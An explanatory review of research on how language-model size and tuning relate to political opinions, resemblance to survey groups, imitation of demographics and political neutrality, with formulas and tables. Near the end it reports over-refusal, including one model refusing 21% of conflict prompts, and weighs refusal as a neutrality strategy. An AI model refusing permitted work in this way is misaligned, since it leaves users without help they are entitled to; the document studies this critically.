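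The base models also gave invalid replies 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models, and even their valid replies were hard to interpret. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to assign each reply to one of the permitted answers. Among the replies he checked, its choice matched his own for 93% of those from chat models but only 56% of those from base models. He called the base-model results inconclusive, and noted that a political lean acquired in pretraining might appear only after tuning, even if the tuning was politically neutral.

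Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get usable answers from base models. They showed each model 60 political questions with the answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, then asked a further question about that person's attitudes, repeating this for 192 politicians and seven attitude questions. With these examples, a base model replies "yes" or "no" without any tuning. This is the closest available study to a matched test, because it includes the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at both 8B and 70B.

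The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of the probabilities each model assigned to "yes", in percentage points, and the share of politicians' answers the model predicted correctly. A model that always assigned "yes" a probability near 50% would have a spread close to 0, and one that answered "yes" and "no" equally often with complete certainty would have a spread of 50.

| | Spread, base | Spread, tuned | Correct, base | Correct, tuned |
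|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 38.0 | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.0 | 41.0 | 54.5% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | not tested | 46.4 | not tested | 88.8% |

The base model's probabilities were closer together at 70B than at 8B, while the tuned model's were slightly further apart. The gap in spread between base and tuned models grew from 15 points to 32, as the uptake explanation predicts, but mostly because the base models' spread fell. The models were also predicting the answers of particular politicians, so a wide spread can just mean that a model is distinguishing those who would say yes from those who would say no. The rise in accuracy suggests that the larger tuned models were doing this.

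The models' predictions on one question hint at something more like a default opinion. About 30% of the politicians agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The 8B and 70B base models gave "yes" an average probability of about 48% and 51%. After tuning, the averages were about 1% and 3%, so the models predicted disagreement for almost everyone, including the politicians who had agreed. Haller and colleagues describe this as a reversal of bias, from overestimating agreement to underestimating it, but the probabilities themselves went from an even split to a firm "no". At 405B the average was 32%, close to the true figure, and the model predicted 90% of the individual answers correctly, so the default affected the largest model's predictions least when it had enough information about a person.

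### A preference that appears only after tuning

The clearest example of the uptake pattern across many model sizes is not political. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) tested whether models favour harmless tasks over harmful ones. In the prompt, a user says a coin toss will decide which of two tasks to request. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts whether the user will write "heads" or "tails".

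Nothing in the prompt makes either result more likely. The bias score is the probability of the side that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other side, so an unbiased model scores 0. Nguyen presented each of 100 task pairs in four versions, so that any general tendency to choose "heads" or the task described first cancels out.

The base models of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 had bias scores near zero at every size from 0.5B to 72B, except the largest Qwen, which had a mild bias. In the tuned models, the bias mostly grew with size. It was 0.26 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.58 in Gemma 3 27B, meaning the 27B model gave the harmless side a probability of about 79%. But Gemma 3 4B had a slight bias in the opposite direction, and in one set of results Qwen 2.5 14B scored higher (0.66) than the 32B version (0.58).

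Nguyen also traced the preference through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model didn't have it, and neither did the model after supervised fine-tuning, but it rose sharply with DPO. A parallel version of the model, built for long reasoning, went through the same stages and didn't acquire it. The preference data for the chat version compare replies to users, while those for the reasoning version compare good and bad reasoning, so what the data compare seems to matter more than the training method. This may also explain why, in *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances on contested topics and preference training on a general-purpose dataset changed them little.

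The coin test also bears on nostalgebraist's objection. If the assistant were only a character that the model plays when the assistant speaks, the assistant's preferences should not affect the model's predictions of what the user will write. In most of the tuned models, they did affect those predictions. Nguyen leaves open whether the character influences how the model represents other speakers or whether tuning has changed the underlying predictor.

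These results are an analogy for political opinions, not evidence about them. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful tasks, but they do not usually set out to teach them a position on the welfare state. A fair coin has a correct probability, so a base model that scores zero has made a good prediction, whereas one that splits evenly on taxes may have failed to answer. As with the political questionnaires, the tuned models within a family may also have received different post-training.

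## Whose survey answers models resemble as they grow

A questionnaire score shows which way a model's answers lean. To find out which people give similar answers, researchers compare models with real survey respondents. Some measure which group a model resembles by default, when the prompt gives no hint about who is answering. Others name a group in the prompt and measure how well the model imitates it. Default resemblance and skill at imitation are separate. A model that always answered like a retired farmer could not imitate anyone else, and a model that imitates many groups well might have default answers that match none of them.

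### The survey alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues measure the similarity between two sets of answers with a score they call alignment, here survey alignment:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

Q is the set of questions, |Q| is how many there are, and N is the number of options for a question, leaving out "Refused". D₁(q) and D₂(q) are the distributions of the model's and the group's answers to question q. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The options are numbered in order, so moving an answer by one option counts as 1, moving it by two counts as 2, and so on. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the model's answers all lie at one end of the scale and the group's all lie at the other.

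Suppose a question has four options, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "A great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "A fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while one that always chooses "Not at all" scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score.

### Nine models and sixty American groups

The study took its 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects such as guns, automation, gender and trust in science. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, defined by ideology, religion, income, age and other traits. The models are long out of date, but later studies have largely adopted the method.

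The table gives the scores of seven of the models with very liberal and very conservative people. The "conservative lead" is the score with very conservative people minus the score with very liberal people. The last column gives this lead after the researchers randomized the order of each question's options.

| | Size | Very conservative | Very liberal | Conservative lead | Lead, options shuffled |
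|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada, base | 350M | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| davinci, base | 175B | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| j1-grande, base | 17B | 0.805 | 0.780 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| j1-jumbo, base | 178B | 0.797 | 0.785 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| text-ada-001, tuned | not stated | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| text-davinci-001, tuned | 175B | 0.697 | 0.708 | −0.011 | −0.039 |
| text-davinci-003, tuned | 175B | 0.661 | 0.711 | −0.050 | −0.064 |

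All four base models were closer to very conservative people than to very liberal ones, and in both companies' pairs this gap was smaller for the larger model. Two sizes per family are too few to establish whether this apparent move to the left is a trend. The larger OpenAI model matched both groups less well than ada did, and the gap shrank because the drop was larger for conservatives. When the answer options were shuffled, the gap still fell by half in the OpenAI pair, but it grew in the AI21 pair. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that AI21 may have instruction-tuned j1-grande, since the companies disclosed little about their training.

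The tuned OpenAI models show a clearer difference. The small model's answers were closer to those of very conservative respondents, while text-davinci-001's were closer to those of very liberal ones, and shuffling the answer options widened the gap. This fits the questionnaire results for other tuned models, though this is again only one pair of models. Differences in training had at least as large an effect. Text-davinci-003 is the same size as text-davinci-001, but its lean towards very liberal respondents was more than four times as large in the original option order.

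Santurkar and colleagues also adjusted each group's answer distribution to put almost all the weight on its most common answer. They found that text-davinci-003 had converged on the most common answers among liberals and moderates, and they describe such responses as close to caricature. For example, the model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

The larger base models also did not match the same groups more consistently across topics. For each way of dividing up the population, the researchers found the group each model matched best overall, then calculated the share of topics on which that group was also the model's best match. Averaged over these divisions, the share was 0.62 for ada, 0.56 for davinci, and 0.61 for both AI21 base models.

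None of the nine models gave answers much like the American public's. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

### Religious groups and questions about religion

The base models resembled Christians more than atheists. Ada scored 0.820 with Protestants, 0.823 with Roman Catholics and 0.784 with atheists. It matched people of no particular religion as well as it matched Catholics. The gap between Protestants and atheists was a little smaller in the larger model of each pair, but with shuffled answer options, the larger model had a smaller gap only in the OpenAI pair. Text-davinci-003 scored higher with atheists (0.713) than with Protestants (0.694).

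Attendance at religious services mattered less than religious affiliation in the base models. Ada scored 0.816 with people who attend more than once a week and 0.815 with people who never attend. Text-davinci-002 had a wider gap in the other direction, scoring 0.750 with the most frequent attenders and 0.768 with those who never attend.

These scores cover all 1,498 questions in the polls, only 12 of which are about religion. A model can therefore resemble atheists because it answers questions about science and guns as they do. On the religion questions, text-davinci-002's answers were closest to those of conservatives despite its liberal lean, as were text-davinci-003's. One of these questions asks whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to an organised religion. With so few questions, a handful of answers could decide which group is closest. But the result shows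 why a model's resemblance to a religious group is a poor guide to how it will answer questions about religion.

### Why an undecided model resembles divided groups

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why base models resemble some groups more than others. The models' adjusted answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so they should appear closest to the groups that are most evenly divided.

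With two options, the survey alignment for a question is 1 minus the gap between the group's share for one option and the model's probability for it. A model that gives each option a probability of 50% scores 0.95 against a group divided 55 to 45, and 0.60 against a group divided 90 to 10. It would score the same if the 90% had chosen the other option, so the score doesn't show which side the model favours.

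The same arithmetic can make a model seem to change sides as its answers become firmer. In a hypothetical example, 90% of liberals and 45% of conservatives support a measure.

| Model's probability of "support" | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

At 0.6 the model already favours the liberal majority's answer, yet it resembles conservatives more. At 0.7 it resembles liberals more, though its favoured answer is the same. This makes it hard to separate how strongly a model favours an answer from which group it resembles. If larger tuned models answer more firmly, the group they most resemble can change even if their favoured answer to each question stays the same.

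Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the explanation on the same Pew polls. The groups with the most even answers in their categories were people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found base models to resemble most. People over 65 and the widowed had the least even answers, and both were among the groups that all the models matched poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in the census and two sets of international surveys. The explanation is strong for base models because it predicts the ranking of the groups without assuming anything about the training text. It also makes it less surprising that ada, with 350 million parameters, had the highest score of the nine models for resembling moderates (0.822).

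The explanation works less well for tuned models that give firm answers. Before averaging over option orders, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found three exceptions to the pattern on the polls: Llama 2 70B Chat and the two tuned Llama 3 models. They suggest that tuning's apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also come from option bias. But they did not run OpenAI's models on these polls, and text-davinci-003's answers are far from an even split. Its lean towards the very liberal grew from 0.050 to 0.064 when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options. With the options of some 1,500 questions in random order, a preference for certain letters should favour neither side on average, so it is unlikely to have caused that lean. However, each question had only one random order, so the shuffled scores are not true adjusted responses.

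### Raters of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness

A more recent comparison covers more model sizes but not political questions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 base and tuned models from five families, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The study used the same score as Santurkar and colleagues to compare the probabilities of the five answers with the ratings of 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known.

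When the prompt named no group, all the base models and most of the tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the answers by one point. Every model was closest to college-educated raters, and about as close to men as to women.

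Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, who were in their sixties, while most tuned models were closest to the youngest. But in the Pew polls, people over 65 were among the groups that every model matched worst. So the age group a model resembles seems to depend on the questions as well as the model.

Evenly spread answers can make a model look closer to a group than it is, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparisons in two ways. They equalised the number of raters per group, and they checked whether a model's most probable rating was the group's most common one, which ignores spread. The main rankings mostly held, but when groups had equal numbers of raters, the racial gaps shrank and a few base models no longer followed the pattern.

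Larger tuned models matched the raters better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between the score and the logarithm of model size. This doesn't mean that larger models grew closer to one group in particular, because a model that rates an email's rudeness inaccurately will be far from every group, and correcting that error brings it closer to all of them.

### Countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a tuned Anthropic model's survey answers with those of people in many countries. It used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, and a similarity measure that ignores the order of the options. By default, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model had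 learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its replies were North American.

The model's answers were often much more one-sided than any country's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Of these three groups, the model was closest to Americans, but it was still about 40 points from them, whereas Americans and Turks were 8 points apart.

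The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether size changes which countries a model resembles. The researchers varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also found that models match a few countries well and most countries poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in these international surveys, too, models' answers tend to be closer to those of populations whose opinions are evenly divided, so a close match with a country is weak evidence that a model has absorbed that country's views.

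### Naming a group in the prompt

Among base models, size made little difference to how well they answered survey questions as members of a named social group. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They introduced the group through an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and kept whichever version worked best on each question, which overstates the models' performance. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's answers, but by similar amounts for every group, so the groups they had matched worst still lagged behind. When answering as Republicans, the larger davinci scored 0.832 for similarity to the group's answers and the smaller ada scored 0.821. AI21's larger model scored 0.822 and its smaller one 0.826.

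Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.016) between the size of their 23 models and how much naming the rater's group improved the models' answers. This is compatible with the strong correlation between size and overall match, as an invented example shows. Suppose that raters on average give a comment an offensiveness score of 0.40 and that Black raters give it 0.45. A larger model that answers 0.40 is closer to both scores than a small model that answers 0.70, but it may be no better at predicting how Black raters differ from the rest.

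Naming a group in the prompt improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, but for only five of the 12 tuned models, and it made five others worse. On offensiveness, it moved tuned models further from Black raters, lowering the match by 0.074. Black raters gave scores 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tuned models shifted in the same direction, but by 0.080 and from a different starting point. They also raised their ratings by 0.039 when the prompt named a woman, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. Their ratings reflected a general assumption that certain groups take offence more easily.

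The Anthropic model made a similar mistake with nationality. By default, it almost never called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, compared with about 31% of real Russians, and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, compared with 42.1%. Its explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Naming a country brought the model's answers closer to that country's overall, so a better average can hide a crude stereotype on particular questions. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country did not do this, though *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that language could steer models significantly.

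Other models' answers barely change when the prompt describes a different demographic group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a respondent's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers to Pew questions by less than 2% of the answers' error.

### Acting as a respondent or estimating percentages

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of imitation disagree partly because they test two different tasks. In emulation, a model answers many times as a member of the group, and the researchers add up its answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each option. A political analyst, for example, might estimate a group's answers well but be poor at playing one of its members.

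The study tested three matched pairs of base and tuned models on 59 Pew questions about economics. Some prompts named no group, while others named Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people on high incomes or Protestants. For emulation, the models answered interview questions in free text without seeing the answer options, and another model assigned each reply to an option. This avoids option bias, but the classifying model agreed only moderately well with a human expert (kappa = 0.66).

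The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower numbers are better. An even split would score 0.582.

| | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better at emulation in every pair. The tuned models were better at estimation, though the difference at 7B was negligible. In the two larger pairs, the tuned models were worse at emulation than an even split, although the researchers had raised the temperature to make the replies more varied.

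From OLMo 3 7B to 32B, both the base and the tuned model became better at estimation and slightly worse at emulation. Two sizes from one family are too few for a general conclusion, and the tuned 32B model came from a later version (3.1). But the result suggests that a larger model can estimate people's opinions more accurately without becoming better at answering as they do.

Base models also understated the differences between groups, while tuned models exaggerated them. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared every pair of the six groups and found that emulated groups differed about 70% as much as real ones in the base models, and about twice as much in the tuned models. If real Democrats and Republicans were 20 points apart on a question, a typical base model would put them 14 points apart and a tuned model 40. This may be because a tuned model plays an assistant who is playing a Republican,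 so each answer passes through a single character. The researchers also mention a simpler possibility, that tuning makes a model's replies less varied regardless of any character.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models reproduced a group's answers much more accurately when asked directly for percentages than when asked for single answers. The models were far worse at predicting individuals' answers.

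### How the ability to imitate changes with size

The widest comparison of sizes comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models from 0.5B to 405B on 20 sets of human data, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and personality tests. Their score removes most of the credit that an undecided model gets from the survey alignment score:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

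P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and U is an even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to make two distributions identical. A model that matches people perfectly scores 100, and one that splits its answers evenly scores 0. Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance between P and U across the whole dataset, because dividing by the distance for a single question would mean dividing by zero when people are evenly split.

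Scores generally rose with the logarithm of model size in both base and tuned models. Tuned Qwen 2.5 scored −12.0 at 3B, 23.8 at 32B and 27.6 at 72B, so the 3B model did worse than an even split. The base versions scored 12.3 at 32B and 13.3 at 72B. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

These results don't contradict those for OLMo 3, because Hu and colleagues asked the tuned models to estimate percentages. They read the base models' answers from letter probabilities, so some of the improvement with size could come from larger models having a weaker preference for particular letters. Neither method tests whether a larger model would answer more realistically as an individual respondent.

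Tuning helped most on questions where people largely agree and did harm where they are most divided, with the change coming at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Many political disputes are above that level. Models also had particular trouble with political and religious groups. Compared with predicting a whole population's answers to the same questions, scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt specified how religious people were and by 5.0 when it specified their politics, but by only 1.2 for gender. Some of this may be the earlier scoring problem again, because dividing by a dataset's average still gives a near-even answer a worse score against people who mostly agree with one another, as devout people may on religious questions.

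A simple correction can remove much of a larger model's advantage at estimation. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, asked 15 models about science, American politics and moral values, and found that naming a group did not consistently improve the match with survey answers. They then used real survey answers to learn how to adjust each model's percentages, and applied the adjustment to new questions. When the prompt named a group and asked for percentages, the tuned 7B OLMo 2 trailed the 72B Qwen 2.5 by 9.1 points out of 100 before the adjustment and by 1.3 points after it. The smaller model may still have known much less about the groups, because an adjustment that pulls every answer towards typical human percentages would also raise its score.

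Even the newest models predict differences between groups only slightly better than basic statistics do. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked them to predict how a particular group, such as an age band, answered. The models got the direction of the group's difference from the national result right 79–83% of the time. A statistical model that added each group's usual difference to the national result was right 77% of the time. Imam's own model, which a company he founded sells as part of a commercial product, was right 84% of the time on questions from surveys like those in its training data, but the Claude models were more accurate on new questions.

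## Whether size brings political neutrality

Predicting how Democrats and Republicans would answer is a different skill from treating both fairly, so a larger model is not necessarily more neutral, even though it has learned more about each side's arguments. Neutrality also has several meanings, and a model can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose a user asks whether Senator Smith's bill to raise the minimum wage is a good idea, and 65% of the public support it. A neutral model might do any of the following:

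- Decline to take sides, by setting out the arguments without a verdict.
- Give each side equally good help, by writing as strong a speech for the bill as against it, depending on the request.
- Match the spread of public opinion, by endorsing the bill in about 65% of conversations.
- Treat people alike whatever their party, by giving the same answer if Smith belonged to the other one.

No model can do all of these at once. A model that never gives a verdict cannot endorse the bill 65% of the time. A good speech for the bill takes a side, and readers can judge its fairness only by comparing it with the speech against. If 65% of the public support the bill when a Democrat sponsors it but only 50% when a Republican does, a model that matches public opinion must treat the two senators differently. A model that refuses every political request helps nobody, though it takes no side and treats all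 politicians alike.

Of these four, survey alignment captures only the match with public opinion, and only when the comparison is with the whole population.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Writing about the neutrality of the state, the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, he thought neutral effects impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate. Joseph Raz also considered complete neutrality unattainable, but held that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

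Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to language models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every viewpoint shares. Moderate views are also a political position, and doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They add that no one could confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. On the technical side, training data and human raters introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted reply in a given conversation.

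These arguments are strongest against neutral effects. The point about inaction comes from cases such as wars, where staying out helps the stronger army. It is less clear that a chatbot helps the leading side in a referendum by declining to say how to vote. The arguments are weakest against equal treatment of people, which doesn't require anyone to decide where the political centre is. A model only has to give the same answer when nothing but the name changes, and researchers can test this.

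Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Neutrality leaves people free to decide for themselves, and it suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. But if the quality of information differs between political camps, giving them equal space may mean repeating falsehoods.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Refusing to answer is safe, clear and fair, but it isn't useful and leaves the user no control. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint is useful and fair, but less clear, and someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Giving nearly the same answer regardless of context meets every criterion except user control. They also point out that refusals can create bias if a model refuses only one side's requests,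 even though each refusal looks neutral on its own.

### Changing only the politician's name

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested equal treatment by changing only the name in a sentence. One sentence reads, "After receiving funding from the automotive lobby, X introduced legislation favoring specific corporate interests." The model has to label the politician's intent as public good, populism or lobbying. The sentence points to lobbying whoever X is, so changing the name should not affect the answer.

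The researchers inserted the names of 984 politicians, from the far left to the far right, into about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks: judging intent, leadership, misconduct and the sentiment expressed. They ran the tasks in English, Russian and Chinese on 16 models of 7B to 72B parameters, four of them base models and the rest instruction-tuned. They also ran similar tests with countries and companies.

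For each sentence and name, the researchers calculate a score from the probabilities of the labels:

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the probability of a label and w is its weight, which is higher for more favourable labels. In the intent task, public good counts 3, populism 2 and lobbying 1. They then compare the score with those of all the other names in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

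where μ is the mean score across names and σ is the standard deviation. A politician's bias score is the average of δ over all sentences and tasks. Suppose a model gives lobbying a probability of 0.80, populism 0.15 and public good 0.05 for one name. The score is 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.15, or 1.25. If the mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation 0.05, δ is +2, so the model treats this politician much more favourably than most.

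Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre averaged +0.040, and those of the right and far right averaged −0.052. Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87. Women also scored 0.094 higher than men, and the left and centre groups contain more women (23% compared with 13%), but that would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.092 gap between the political groups. The politicians whom models treated most alike were often little-known people who shared a first name, such as Piotr or Brian, so some of the bias comes from first names rather than party.

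Elbouanani and colleagues found that, ignoring direction, bias averaged 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones. They conclude that scale amplifies bias, but the difference of 0.29 standard deviations is small by their own guidelines. They do not give the figures for politicians separately from those for countries and companies.

The bias scores also call for caution because the formula divides by σ, which removes the size of a name's effect and leaves only its rank and relative distance from the others. A model whose scores differ by no more than 0.001 between names, but always in the same order, would get large bias scores. A model whose scores differ by 0.5, but in a different order for each sentence, would get bias scores near zero, although only this model would often change its label because of a name. Larger models may therefore score higher because they rank politicians more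 consistently from one sentence to the next, just as they often answer reworded questions more consistently. The audit doesn't show that a name changes their labels more often.

Tuned models had an average bias of 0.346, compared with 0.432 for base models. By the researchers' guidelines, this difference is negligible (0.09 standard deviations). Both figures are more than three times those in the size comparison, so the two comparisons must have averaged the scores differently or used different subsets. The paper also gives the same two numbers as a measure of variation between languages, which may be a mistake. Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence. For politicians and countries, the tuned versions of Qwen 3 8B and 14B had clearly less bias than their base versions.

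Tuning can plausibly reduce this bias while strengthening stated opinions. In the audit, the sentence contains evidence for the right label, and tuning teaches a model to follow the instruction and use that evidence. Suppose the evidence multiplies the odds of the right label by 3 in a base model and by 50 in its tuned version, and a disliked name halves the odds in both. If the odds start out even, the name lowers the probability of the right label from 0.75 to 0.60 in the base model, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 in the tuned one. The small differences that remain may be mostly noise, which averages out over 1,000 sentences. When a user asks whether taxes are too high, the prompt contains no such evidence, so the tuned model answers with the default positions of its assistant character.

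The sentences were less clear-cut than this explanation assumes. On the leadership task, the models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.47. When the text leaves that much doubt about the label, a name is more likely to influence it. Replacing the name with "X" did not significantly change accuracy, so a company that uses a model to label text about politicians could remove this source of bias by doing the same.

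### Balance in news summaries

In news summarisation, a more ordinary task, the results depend on the model family. *When Bigger Isn't Better*, from April 2026, covers 13 tuned models and 181 news events, each reported by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each event, the models summarised all the articles, and a classifier judged the political leaning of the summaries.

The table shows the smallest, a medium-sized and the largest model in each family. The first two columns give the left-leaning and right-leaning shares of the summaries when the articles were evenly balanced, so a balanced summary would have 33% of each. The third gives the gap between the most and least represented leanings across all events, and the last gives the share of sentences with a neutral tone.

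| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Gap | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 38% | 54 points | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 55% | 48 points | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 66% | 58 points | 45% |
| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 50% | 57 points | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 54% | 59 points | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 56% | 61 points | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 39% | 57 points | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 48% | 55 points | 41% |
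| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 51% | 50 points | 53% |

When summarizing other people's opinions, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 moved to the right as model size increased, while Llama 3's balance between left and right hardly changed. On the Political Compass, Gemma 3 moved to the left as size increased, so a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it will summarize other people's.

The researchers conclude that medium-sized models are the fairest overall. That fits Gemma 3, whose 12B model had the smallest gap and the most neutral tone in its family, but it fits Qwen 2.5 less well. Qwen's 72B model did best in its family on both measures, but its summaries differed most from the articles in political mix of all 13 models. They also resembled the articles least overall, so the model's unusual scores may partly reflect poor summarising.

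The classifier is another source of uncertainty. It found centrist content in fewer than a quarter of cases for every model, which could mean that the models omit centrist material or that the classifier rarely detects it in a short summary. Comparisons between model sizes are more reliable than the percentages because the same classifier was applied to every model.

### Swapping the countries in a conflict

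*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models treat countries, rather than parties, equally. It covered seven tuned models, including two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5. Each test consisted of two prompts about the same invented violation of international law. In one version, Russia bombs an apartment building and kills 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the other, Ukraine bombs it and kills 106 Russians. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the victim.

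Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two replies and scored their differences from 0 to 3 on each of five aspects: loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The total ranges from 0, for identical treatment, to 15. Any two long replies differ somewhat, so the researchers also used control pairs of either invented countries or countries at peace, such as France and Germany. The difference between the conflict pairs and the controls shows how much of the unevenness comes from the countries involved.

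| | Conflict pairs | Control pairs | Difference (95% interval) | Conflict pairs without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 (0.45 to 1.12) | 4.39 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 (0.22 to 1.07) | 2.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 (1.53 to 2.68) | 3.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 (1.33 to 2.14) | 3.79 |

In both families, the larger model treated the two sides of a conflict more evenly. In GPT-OSS, however, most of the improvement was a general gain in consistency. The 120B model scored 1.66 points lower than the 20B model on conflict pairs, but it also scored 1.52 points lower on the controls, so the part of the score that depends on the countries fell by 0.14. In Qwen 3.5, that part fell by 0.38. The intervals for the two sizes overlap in both families, so neither drop is clear evidence that size has an effect.

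Refusals also affect the scores, because refusing both versions of a prompt counts as equal treatment. GPT-OSS 120B refused 21% of the conflict prompts, usually in both versions, compared with 0.7% for the 20B model. It still scores better than the 20B model when refusals are left out. The larger Qwen 3.5 model scores better than the smaller one with refusals included, but slightly worse without them. These comparisons without refusals are rough, because they remove different prompts for each model. The smaller Qwen model also rejected the premise of the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22% of pairs, while the larger one did so in 14%. A model may do this because one version contradicts what it has learned about the real conflict. The correction may then be accurate, but a user who asks about the other country still gets a different kind of answer.

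The name-swap audit and Abboud and colleagues' *Poli-Bias* measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Larger models had more bias in the audit, which measures how consistently a model ranks names, however small the effect. *Poli-Bias* measures visible differences between two written replies. A larger model could have more stable associations with each country and still write more evenly about them.

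### Training models to be even-handed

Developers do not rely on scale to make their models neutral. OpenAI's specification for its models sets neutrality goals, and Anthropic adds instructions on even-handedness to conversations on its website. Both companies also published tests in late 2025. OpenAI's test scores single replies for five kinds of bias. Anthropic's test gives the model paired requests from opposing sides of a dispute and checks whether it treats them comparably, by helping with both or declining both.

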